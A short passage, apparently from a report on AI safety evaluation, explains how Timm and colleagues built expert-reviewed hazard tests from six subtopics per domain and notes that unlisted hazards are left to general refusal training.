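Expert tests cover only hazards that somebody has listed. Timm and colleagues defined six subtopics for each domain, then generated technical requests, which specialists reviewed. This makes the tests more realistic for known dangers but leaves out hazards that neither the developers nor the testers have considered. Those hazards are the most likely to be covered only by general refusal training.
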